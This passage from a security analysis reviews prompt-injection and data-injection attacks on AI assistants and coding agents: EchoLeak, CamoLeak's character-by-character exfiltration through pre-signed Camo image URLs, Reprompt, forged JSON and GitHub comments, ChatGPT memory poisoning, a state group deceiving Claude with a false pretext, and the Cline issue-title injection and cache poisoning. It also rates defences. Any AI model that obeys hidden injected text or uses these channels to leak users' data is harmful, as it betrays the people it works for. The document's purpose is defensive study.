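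Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May, on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of that advisory, describes the flaw as fully mitigated, with nothing for customers to do, and lists "No" under "Exploited". Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft runs both Copilot and the Teams service, so it could check its own records for the attack. Its statement is therefore better evidence than Aim Labs not having heard of a victim.

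### How CamoLeak worked

GitHub keeps code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can usually propose a change to a public repository by opening a pull request, a page with a description and a discussion that the project's developers review. A developer can ask Copilot Chat to explain the page. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found that someone who opened a pull request could use it to steal code from a developer who read the page. He describes the attack in *CamoLeak*.

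GitHub lets authors put hidden comments in a pull request description, and Mayraz put his instructions in one. The project's owner received the normal notification of a comment, but the hidden text didn't appear there or anywhere else. Mayraz then logged in as a different user and asked Copilot Chat to explain the pull request, and it followed the hidden instructions. In one test, it recommended that the user install a malicious package, so the attack could also cause the harm classed earlier as a wrong action.

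Copilot Chat has the same permissions as the person using it. The hidden instructions could therefore make it open a private repository accessible to the victim, encode the contents and add them to a link. Mayraz tested this successfully on a private repository belonging to Legit Security, but the victim had to click the link. An image on an outside server would not work because GitHub's content security policy allowed images only from GitHub's own domains.

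Many public projects nevertheless show images from other sites in their descriptions. GitHub makes this possible with a proxy (a server that fetches things on somebody else's behalf) called Camo. When a user saves text that contains an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with a Camo address that includes a signature,

*s* = HMAC(*k*, *address*),

where *k* is a key that only GitHub holds. HMAC is a standard function whose result nobody can work out without the key. Camo checks the signature and fetches the image only if it is valid. Suppose an injection makes Copilot write a Camo address with a stolen password in it. Copilot doesn't have the key, so the signature is wrong and Camo fetches nothing. The trick that Aim Labs played with Teams would have failed here.

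Mayraz got around this by having GitHub sign the addresses in advance. He made one image address on his own server for each letter and symbol, sent them all through GitHub's ordinary API, and got back a valid Camo address for each. The hidden comment listed these Camo addresses and asked Copilot to play a game in which it drew the secret text with the images, one for each character. When the victim's browser loaded the images, Camo fetched them from Mayraz's server, and the order of the requests spelled out the text. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the victim saw nothing. Browsers reuse images they have already loaded, which would have lost repeated letters, so Mayraz also had Copilot add a new random number to each address.

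The signature check worked as intended, because GitHub had signed every address that Camo fetched. The choice of addresses carried the information. With *m* signed addresses, *n* requests can encode *mⁿ* different messages, so each request carries log₂ *m* bits, or six bits with 64 symbols. A 40-character password needs 40 images. The kind of 5 KB training recipe discussed earlier would need about 5,000, and Copilot would have to write out a long address for each one. Legit Security gives no figure for how much text a single answer could carry. The method looks well suited to passwords and short passages, but not to a whole codebase unless the attacker repeats it many times or finds a denser code.

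### What CamoLeak took

Mayraz extracted the description of a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw with no patch yet, from a private project's list of issues. He also had Copilot search the victim's entire codebase for "AWS_KEY", a label developers use for Amazon cloud keys, and send out the result. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* also lists cloud keys and undisclosed bugs among the leaked data.

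Legit Security gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.6 but lists no CVE number. GitHub told the company that it had fixed the problem as of 14 August 2025. The fix stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images. Press coverage followed in October. OffSeq's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes a narrower fix that blocked only this use of Camo addresses, but Mayraz, who dealt with GitHub directly, is the better source.

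No malicious use of CamoLeak is known. OffSeq writes that nobody had observed a public exploit, and Legit Security describes only its own tests. This is weaker evidence than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because neither company can see GitHub's records. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, counts the leak of private source code as actual harm, which seems too strong a label for code that a researcher took in a test.

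### The two attacks compared

| | EchoLeak | CamoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Who can plant the text | Anyone who can email an employee | Anyone who can open a pull request that the victim will read |
| What triggers the attack | The employee asks a question that retrieves the email | The developer asks about the pull request |
| Whose permissions it uses | The employee's | The developer's |
| What it can take | Whatever is in the context at that moment | Whatever Copilot Chat can look up for the developer |
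| Controls that failed | Injection filter, link removal, list of permitted image domains | List of permitted image domains, signed image addresses |
| Way out | A Teams service that fetched any address | Camo, using addresses that GitHub had signed |
| Severity score | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 elsewhere | 9.6 |
| Fix | On Microsoft's servers, May 2025 | Images turned off, by 14 August 2025 |
| Known malicious use | None | None |

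CamoLeak gave the attacker more control than EchoLeak over what to steal. Aim Labs could take only what the employee's question brought into the context, while Mayraz could name a repository or a search term. EchoLeak was easier to deliver, because almost every employee has an email address but only some review code.

Both attacks used a trusted proxy to get around the list of permitted domains. Such a list controls which servers the browser contacts, but not what those servers do next. If *A* is the set of permitted servers and *F*(*a*) is the set of addresses that server *a* will fetch on request, then the data can reach

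*A* ∪ ⋃ *F*(*a*), taken over every *a* in *A*.

The Teams service would fetch any address, so a list of allowed domains that included it did not block any destination. The list also covered every subdomain of Teams, SharePoint and Bing, which left a security team with a lot of software to check for hidden relays. Camo fetched only signed addresses, but anyone could get more addresses signed, and an attacker needs only two to send a message in ones and zeros.

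Microsoft could therefore fix its relay by restricting what it fetched, but better signatures wouldn't have helped GitHub. GitHub could have had its proxy download each image once, when it signed the address, and serve only the stored copy afterwards. The attacker's server would then have received no later requests to log. GitHub instead turned images off, which was quicker and leaves less to go wrong. That doesn't prevent the injection itself, and Mayraz had already shown that a link could carry the same data if the victim clicked it.

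Reddy and Gujral rate their proposed defences against each step of EchoLeak, and expect a signed image proxy to block both the automatic loading of the image and the theft as a whole. CamoLeak is a counterexample. Their version of the proxy adds an expiry time to each signature, but an attacker could have a new batch of image URLs signed before each attempt. They call the ratings theoretical and say they ran no experiments, although one sentence in the paper refers to coverage "in our tests". They also suggest tagging outside text so that the model won't obey it, but Ye and colleagues' results on role tags give good reason to doubt that this would work.

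Their proposal to keep outside material away from internal data is more promising. If Copilot never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal matters, EchoLeak would fail before the model read the malicious email. The rule is harder to apply to CamoLeak, because the developer is asking about the outsider's text. GitHub would have to block access to private repositories while the assistant reads a public pull request. Developers would lose some useful answers, since a reviewer may want to compare a proposed change with private code. The other option is to accept that the model may follow the attacker's instructions, and to close every channel through which it could send data out. CaMeL and Lockdown Mode, two designs for containing a hijacked assistant, try to do this.

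### Why CamoLeak matters more to an AI developer

EchoLeak threatened the documents and correspondence that any company has. CamoLeak reached source code, which contains many of an AI developer's algorithmic insights covered by RAND's entry on code assistants. An attacker may be able to use a cloud key left in the code to access the storage that holds the model weights, or use the description of an unpatched flaw to get into another system.

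Many AI developers are exposed to this attack because they publish some of their software and accept contributions from strangers, so their engineers have to read pull requests from outside. If an engineer asks Copilot about one while using an account that can open the company's private repositories, text hidden in the pull request can make Copilot read those repositories too. A company would have had little to lose to CamoLeak if it kept its research code off GitHub, gave engineers a separate account for public projects, or had them review outside code without asking Copilot about it.

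Assistants that run on a developer's own computer can expose even more. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes Forever Security's tests of the browsers inside five coding assistants. In the attack on OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, a developer asks the assistant to set up a project that looks like a financial report. The assistant offers a link to a page in the project, and if the developer clicks it, the page can read files elsewhere on the disk. On Forever's test machine, the page collected server login keys and tokens for npm, a service that distributes software packages, and sent them out.

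The error here is in the browser software, and the model only offers the link. Anthropic and Microsoft rejected Forever's reports, saying that the developer must first agree to trust the project's folder. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that everyone agrees to this because an assistant is useless in an untrusted project. Anthropic did accept a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

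### Reprompt and later leaks

In January 2026, the data security company Varonis disclosed another leak in a Microsoft assistant. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, that began when the user clicked a genuine Microsoft link. Text at the end of the link filled in the user's prompt and ran it, so the injected instructions looked like the user's own request. A filter that searches retrieved emails for commands would have missed them because they did not arrive in an email the assistant retrieved.

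Copilot had a safeguard that removed private data from the addresses it fetched, but it checked only the first request, so Varonis told Copilot to do everything twice. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, the safeguard removed the phrase from the first request but not the second. The attacker's server could then reply with new instructions and extract more data step by step, even after the victim had closed the tab. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) dates the patch to January 2026. Despite its headline, the article describes research by Varonis, which reports no malicious use. Business customers on Microsoft 365 Copilot weren't affected.

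Reprompt needed no image or trusted proxy, because Copilot fetched the attacker's address itself. In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack that did use a trusted proxy, this time in the business product that EchoLeak had affected. The attack again began with a Microsoft link, whose instructions told Copilot to search the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image address. Microsoft's software turned such images into harmless text only once the answer was complete, so the browser loaded the image while Copilot was still writing. The request went to Bing's image search, which fetched the attacker's address to analyse the picture. A leaked subject line can do damage if it contains a login code.

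Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Aim Labs published a year earlier, so the EchoLeak fix had evidently not removed every relay the list allowed. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but The Hacker News (2026) reports numerical scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The article describes a proof of concept with no observed exploitation, and Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

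Some of these fixes were slow. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a second one-click leak in Copilot Personal that could make the assistant read email from a connected Gmail account and send out passwords it found. Varonis reported the leak in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited it in those eight months.

Cato AI Labs, the renamed team that found EchoLeak, has since found three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, an article on the Russian news site Pravda.ru. One again used an image relayed through Bing. In another, Copilot saved a file with a link containing the stolen data, and Microsoft's background software opened the link within one to eight minutes, without the user opening the file. In the third, Copilot ran code that sent the data straight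 to the attacker, although Microsoft had documented that the environment blocked outgoing traffic. Pravda.ru dates Microsoft's fixes to September and November 2026 and reports that the researchers knew of no real attacks.

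## False facts that make an agent act wrongly

EchoLeak, CamoLeak and Reprompt all gave the assistant a new task. An attacker can also leave the task unchanged and falsify the facts the model relies on. For example, if a buyer asks an agent to pay the invoice that the finance director approved, an attacker can get paid by making the model treat his own invoice as the approved one, without injecting a command to pay it.

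An attacker can make a model mistake the attacker's text for a fact that the software supplied, such as the sender of an email or the result of an earlier check. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this agent data injection. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, they demonstrated it on browsing and coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### How text passes for a sender or a button

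A tool usually returns its results to the model in a structured format. In JSON, one of the most common, each item is a set of names and values, and delimiters (quotation marks, colons and curly brackets) show where each part starts and stops. An email in this format has a sender, which the mail service fills in, and a body, which the writer controls completely.

Suppose the body of the attacker's email contains a passage that looks like the end of that email and the start of another from the user's colleague Alice. The mail tool escapes the body by putting a backslash before each quotation mark. A parser, which is a program that reads a format by fixed rules, treats the escaped quotation marks as ordinary text, so it finds one email, from the attacker. A language model instead infers the structure from how the text looks, and often finds a second email, from Alice.

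Choi and colleagues write the difference from an ordinary injection as two approximations. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the data that the software vouches for, *U* the data that outsiders can write, and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*. A smuggled command works if

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*),

that is, if the model responds almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. Agent data injection works if

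LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*),

so the instructions stay as they were and the attacker's text joins the trusted facts.

SQL injection also relies on delimiters, but the attacker has to get them exactly right, and escaping makes them harmless. This attack can work even when the delimiters are poor imitations. With GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, forged JSON succeeded 42% of the time with escaped quotation marks and 39% with dollar signs in their place. The forgery's overall structure mattered more. Across six models, a complete fake item succeeded in 31–43% of attempts, while loose fake fields that didn't form a valid item succeeded in only 12–20%. Similarly, Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage mattered more than the role tag around it.

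### Three attacks on working agents

The first attack used a product review on a test shopping site. A browsing agent gives the model a summary of the web page instead of the raw page. Each button and piece of text in the summary has a number, and the agent keeps a private list that links each number to the real element. Choi and colleagues wrote a review containing a fake entry for a "Read More" button, with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. When the user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model chose to click "Read More" to see the rest. The agent looked up the number in its list and clicked "Buy Now".

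The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. All three numbered the elements in order, so an attacker could predict the right number. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which gives each element a random eight-character identifier.

The second attack exploited a sensible precaution. Developers often look for fixes to errors in a project's public discussions on GitHub, where anyone can comment. A careful developer tells the coding agent to apply only a fix suggested by a maintainer (someone who runs the project). The researchers posted a comment containing text that looked like a separate comment, with a maintainer's name and role, and recommended installing a malicious package. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all accepted the fake comment as the maintainer's. These agents normally check who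 wrote a comment and refuse commands from strangers, but they identify the author by reading the text, which the attacker had altered.

In the third attack, the researchers forged a record of the agent fetching code for review. A developer asks the agent to review a pull request and merge it (add the change to the project) if it looks good. The agent normally reads the description, then calls a tool to fetch the changed code. The attacker's description contained a fake copy of that tool call and its result, which showed a harmless change to a login page. The same three coding agents treated the code as already fetched, judged the harmless change safe and moved to merge the real one. In the Claude Code test, the real change added a script to the login page that displayed the visitor's cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in.

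An attacker has to know a record's format to forge it. Anyone who runs a coding agent can see how it receives GitHub comments. The markers around tool calls are harder to learn because the AI company's servers add them, so the researchers had to jailbreak the models to find them. Choi told The Hacker News that this worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini, though the effort varied. A company's small and large models tend to share a format, so an attacker can get it from the small one, which is easier to jailbreak.

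AI developers with public projects are exposed to both GitHub attacks, as they were to CamoLeak. With the forged comment, an attacker can run a program on an engineer's computer and access whatever keys and files are there. With the forged check, an attacker can get code into software that the company may later use or publish.

### What the user approves

By default, all three coding agents asked the user to approve the attacker's command before running it, and Claude in Chrome asked before it clicked. The researchers' screenshots show why this didn't help much. The browser's dialog named the website, but not the button Claude was about to click or the reason. Claude Code's dialog for the malicious package described it as suggested by a maintainer, because the model had misread the comment before writing the description. Its dialog for the merge gave only the pull request number.

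The dialogs for the click and the merge gave the user too little information, and the one for the package gave false information. An agent could easily name the button in the click dialog, but to correct the false description, the package dialog would have to take the author's name directly from GitHub's data instead of the model's summary. A suspicious developer could also check the GitHub page, although, as Choi and colleagues remark of the merge, checking by hand defeats the purpose of an automated review.

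The researchers didn't test how many people would click "approve", so their claim that users would probably accept these requests is a plausible judgement. If they are right, this is a problem for Meta's Rule of Two, which relies partly on a person's approval, because that approval is only as reliable as the facts in the dialog. Some users also turn approval requests off. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) reports that Claude's browser extension has a mode named "Act without asking", and that an unrelated flaw became more severe in that mode.

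### How often the forgery works, and against which defences

Choi and colleagues give no success rates for the three demonstrations, but they measured rates in two separate experiments. In the first, they gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a single tool result containing a forgery and asked a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment. The attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's data. On JSON, success rates ranged from 31% for Gemini 3 Pro to 43% for Gemini 3 Flash. On web pages, they ranged from 33% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for both OpenAI models.

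The web forgeries had an advantage because real browsing agents don't escape anything, so the attacker can use the genuine delimiters. The web rates are all multiples of 1/15, which suggests that each is based on as few as 15 attacks. They are good evidence that every model can be fooled this way, but weak evidence about which model is safest.

The second experiment used whole agents and is closer to real use. It ran GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and Slack messaging. The researchers added 108 data injections to the set's 935 ordinary injections, and counted a success when the agent took the attacker's intended action or gave the attacker's answer. The data injections worked about half the time, while the ordinary ones almost never worked, even with no added defence.

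| Defence | What it does | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Screens incoming text for injected commands | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Uses a second model to compare actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable tag to each field's name | 28.7% |
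| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps outside text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tools and their inputs by written rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence of outside data | 0% |

Prompt Guard detected none of the 108 forgeries, as expected of a filter for commands. AlignmentCheck let 94 through and referred 14 to a human reviewer. For 13 of those 14, the reason it gave was unrelated to the forged data, so the reviewer would have checked the wrong thing.

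The only complete defence, CaMeL's strict setting, cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished when nobody was attacking from 86.5% to 36.5%. CaMeL's normal setting might do better than its results in the table, because the researchers traced its failures to a bug that dropped the labels on outside data. With random field names, the agent still finished 83.3% of ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that got past this defence added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction, which the agent included in its total.

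The first experiment's results for random tags are harder to interpret. If a tag works because it is secret, an attacker who guesses it should succeed again. That happened on web pages, where attacks with a correct guess fooled Claude Opus 4.5 73% of the time, more than double the rate with no defence. On JSON, attacks with a correct guess still failed at least 97% of the time. Choi and colleagues count this in the defence's favour, but it means that something other than secrecy protected the JSON, possibly the extra instruction in that test to trust only tagged fields.

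An alternative is to strip delimiters from outside text. This cut the attack success rate on JSON to 3% or less, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary JSON questions from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths use the same characters.

A better design would have ordinary software extract the important facts, since a parser never classified the forged email as real. *SPILLWAY* (2026) does something similar for the destination of an action, such as the recipient of a payment, by taking the allowed destinations from the user's task and from fixed fields in tool results. This should help when the important fact has its own field, but it can't help when the agent has to find the fact in prose.

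OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports, but Nanobrowser hadn't replied when the paper appeared in July 2026. Choi told The Hacker News that the three large companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that nobody had told his team of any fix, shipped or planned. The Hacker News found no public report of a real attack. In *Agent Data Injection*, a post on his laboratory's website, Choi adds that the shopping attack still worked on Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than those in the paper, but he gives no success rate.

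### False memories in later sessions

The forgeries above last only as long as the context that contains them, but an assistant that keeps notes between sessions can retain a false fact for much longer. The note may later appear without the page or document it came from. Suppose the furniture maker's assistant reads a forged letter and notes that a supplier has changed banks. When the buyer asks it to prepare a payment a month later, the assistant sees the note but not the letter, which might have aroused suspicion.

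In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that outsiders could write to ChatGPT's memory. His blog post, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, describes doing this through a shared document, an uploaded image and a web page. The user only had to bring the attacker's material into a chat. Rehberger planted the false facts that the user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the Earth was flat, and ChatGPT drew on them in later conversations. According to PC Perspective's *OpenAI’s Long Term Memory Can Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2024), OpenAI first treated his report as a safety matter, not a security flaw, and started on a fix after he built a more alarming demonstration.

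In that version, the memory held an instruction to send the conversation to Rehberger's server, and it kept working in new chats long after the page that planted it was gone. OpenAI's fix closed this exfiltration channel. TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* adds that an interface OpenAI had introduced also prevented the theft in ChatGPT's web version. Neither measure stopped outside text from creating memories, as Rehberger pointed out in remarks that Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* reproduces. The fix therefore blocked the stored command but left the false memories about the user's age and the flat Earth in place. It also would not have stopped a false bank account, which does its damage without sending anything to the attacker.

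Attackers don't seem to use the technique widely. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that the demonstrations still come mainly from researchers. He recommends that every memory carry its source and date, that doubtful ones expire, and that a person approve irreversible actions such as payments.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a defence built on recorded sources. If a memory's source or the user's confirmation is missing, the software refuses the action that depends on it. In the largest set of attacks, none of 629 attempts led to an unauthorised action. If the true rate were 0.5%, a run with no successes would have a probability of

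(1 − 0.005)⁶²⁹ ≈ 0.04,

so the real rate for attacks like these is probably lower than that. But when 20% of the source labels were missing, the agent completed only 81% of legitimate actions. The defence also assumes that the labels are honest. If the model wrote them itself, a forged sender of the kind that Choi and colleagues produced could end up in the memory as its official source. The software has to record the source when it fetches the document, before the model has read it.

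### A false story from the user

In agent data injection and memory poisoning, an outsider deceives an assistant working for someone else, but users can also lie to the assistant themselves. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group attacked roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

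Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using Claude for defensive testing. In Anthropic's shorter account, they told Claude it was an employee of such a firm. Their software also divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude sessions without revealing the wider purpose. Security testers do all these jobs legitimately. Anthropic calls this a jailbreak, but it needed no strange wording, and every request would have been proper if the story had been true.

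Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. They approved the move from scanning to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. At peak activity, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected this a day later.

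The 80–90% estimate is less certain than it sounds. Anthropic derived it from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests, and doesn't define the unit of work. In the report's two worked examples, Claude works for one to six hours and a person for two to twenty minutes, which puts the human share somewhere between 1% and 14%. That excludes the time spent building the attack software. Anthropic can also see only what happens on its own service, so it would have missed anything the operators did by hand or with other tools. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes invented findings or reported passwords that didn't work.

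Outside experts doubted the figure for other reasons. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked, in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), why models would do for attackers what they won't do for anyone else. The article also noted the low success rate and the familiar open-source tools. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science, in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, that the case looked like a hybrid, with people supervising the critical decisions. The researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the report's lack of transparency, according to CyberScoop. His criticism is fair, because Anthropic names no victims and publishes none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let other defenders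 look for the same intruders.

These objections mostly concern how much Claude did and how new it was. Mitrokotsa accepts that the operators disguised their requests as legitimate tests, and the disguise would matter just as much even if Claude had done only half the work. But Anthropic is the only source for what the operators wrote, and it hasn't published their prompts.

### How a false premise differs from a smuggled command

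When an injected command makes an agent do something its user didn't ask for, a defender can look for the mismatch between the request and the action. The forged comment, the false memory and the invented security firm leave no such mismatch, because each action would be a reasonable response to the request if the false facts were true. A second model that reads the same context is likely to reach the same conclusion as the agent, which is probably why AlignmentCheck did so badly.

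*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) found a similar limit when it tested agents with access to several customers' data. Claude and the newest GPT models in the test refused every blatant injection. The agents were also given an ordinary business request that a legitimate user might make. Some models declined it, but in all 26 cases where the model went ahead, the request succeeded because the software allowed it. No detector can tell from the wording whether such a request is honest. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) points out that a team building on another company's model can change what the model is allowed to do but not what it treats as true.

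Defenders have to check different kinds of facts in different places. GitHub records who posted the comment, so a few lines of ordinary code could compare the model's version with that record before anything runs. The source of a memory can be checked only if the software saved it when the memory was stored. A conversation can't establish whether the user works for a security firm, so the provider has to verify that separately, for example by checking customers' identities before allowing security work, or else watch what an account does over many sessions. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 through the group's sustained pattern of activity, but by then the group had already broken into several targets.

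## The Cline incident: from an issue title to a tampered release

The attack on Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, put an unauthorised release on users' computers, whereas EchoLeak, CamoLeak and the forged GitHub comments have no known victims. On 17 February 2026, an intruder published a new version of Cline's command-line program. Eight days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described in *Clinejection* how a stranger could steal Cline's publishing credentials by filing a bug report with a crafted title. Saoud Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives Cline's account. Khan and Rizwan agree on how the theft could have happened, but neither proves that the intruder used this method.

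### From a bug report to the publishing keys

Projects on GitHub can run automated jobs in response to events, such as a user opening an issue (a bug report or request). The jobs that test, package and publish the software make up its build pipeline. On 21 December 2025, Cline added a job in which Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. The job used Claude Code Action, a component that Anthropic publishes for running Claude inside GitHub jobs.

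Claude Code Action can restrict who starts it, but Cline's settings let anyone with a GitHub account do so. The job then pasted the issue's title into Claude's instructions. In Khan's test, the title was a fake error message with an instruction for Claude to install a helper package before continuing.

Claude could do this because the job let it run commands. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, so the attacker's code ran before Claude could inspect it. The package's address also seemed to belong to Cline's repository, because GitHub lets such an address point to code in a stranger's copy of the project. RAND would class this step as prompt-triggered code execution.

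At this point the attacker would control only a temporary machine with little of value on it. Cline had limited the job to reading the repository and writing to issues, and the only secret directly exposed was a key for Anthropic's models. But the job also had access to the project's cache, which stores files so that jobs don't have to download them again. Any job on a project's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if it isn't configured to use it. Cline's nightly job, which published a test version at around 2 a.m. UTC, loaded software packages from this cache.

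The nightly job looked up those packages under a key of the form

key = operating system + "npm" + hash(*L*),

where *L* is the lock file, a list of the exact package versions that the project needs. If a developer changes the list, the hash changes too, so the job can't pick up out-of-date packages by mistake. However, the hash depends only on the list and says nothing about the stored files. Cline's lock file is public, so an attacker could work out the key and store other files under it.

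GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a cache entry, but it deletes the least recently used entries when a project's cache exceeds 10 GB. It did this once a day until November 2025 and has done it immediately since. Code in the issue job could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then store its own files under their keys, within minutes. Khan had already published a tool, Cacheract, that automates the process.

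The next nightly job would restore the planted files and run the attacker's code with access to three publishing credentials, one for npm and one each for VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute code editor extensions. Cline used these credentials for its test version, but they also worked for normal releases, because the marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher, npm ties it to the package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both versions. A thief could therefore have sent an update to every user of Cline, which had recently celebrated five million installations.

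### Thirty-nine days from report to fix

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue job. |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan writes to a Cline developer, then to the chief executive. Neither replies. |
| 31 January to 3 February | Several of Cline's nightly jobs fail in an unusual way. |
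| 7 February | Khan emails again and gets only a ticket number. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Within 30 minutes, Cline removes the job and starts replacing credentials. |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that Cline's npm and OpenVSX credentials still work. |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing credentials. |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | The intruder publishes version 2.3.0 with the old npm credential. |
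| 17 February, 11:23 to 11:30 a.m. | Cline publishes version 2.4.0 and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated. It also revokes the right credential. |

On 9 February, Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Rizwan explains that the team checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token didn't appear there. The anonymous sender was therefore right about npm. The claim about OpenVSX has no similar support, because Rizwan says Cline replaced that token on 9 February and found no unauthorised version on OpenVSX.

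### What the unauthorised release did

Version 2.3.0 contained the same Cline program as the previous release, byte for byte. The only changes were the version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer during installation. The release was available for about eight hours, and Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads from the security company StepSecurity. The number of people affected may be smaller, since automated jobs download packages too. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

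Rizwan says the release delivered no malicious code, because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the release as malicious. Rizwan is right about the program, but the users never agreed to install it. The intruder could also have used the same script to copy the users' source code and login keys. Cline checked its other releases from the whole period and found none that it hadn't authorised, so the editor extensions, which often update automatically, were unaffected.

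### What the record proves about the intruder

Khan tested only the first part of the chain. He copied Cline's repository, changed only the job's logging, and ran the job with his own key. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. For the rest of the chain, he relied on Cline's public job files and on his success with the same cache technique in other projects.

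Somebody certainly used Cline's npm token on 17 February. There is also good evidence that somebody had poisoned the cache before Khan published. The nightly jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February stopped at a clean-up step without producing any output, which Khan says is extremely rare in normal use but typical of Cacheract when it malfunctions. One job also appears to have restored a cache entry that lacked the expected packages.

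The intruder had to run code in a job on the main branch to poison the cache, and the issue job was the easiest to reach. Cline's audit found no unauthorised changes to its source code, which makes a hijacked developer account less likely. But Khan calls it "unclear" whether the intruder came in through the issue job, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) overstates the evidence by presenting it as fact that the intruder exploited the same flaw.

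An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, argues that a bug hunter found Khan's public test and used it on Cline before Khan disclosed the flaw. That is plausible, but an attacker could have carried out the attack without Khan's test, because the security company Aikido had already described the same dangerous settings and anyone could download Cacheract. The person who poisoned the cache, the anonymous sender and the publisher of version 2.3.0 may also have been different people. Neither Khan nor Rizwan published the crafted issue or a log of the job that read it, which would be the best evidence that the attack came through an issue.

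### What would have broken the chain

Cline could have limited the issue job to people with permission to change the project, or required a developer to approve each issue before Claude read it. Either measure would have stopped a stranger from starting the attack. But both would also have made the automatic first response less useful, since it mainly helps with issues from strangers.

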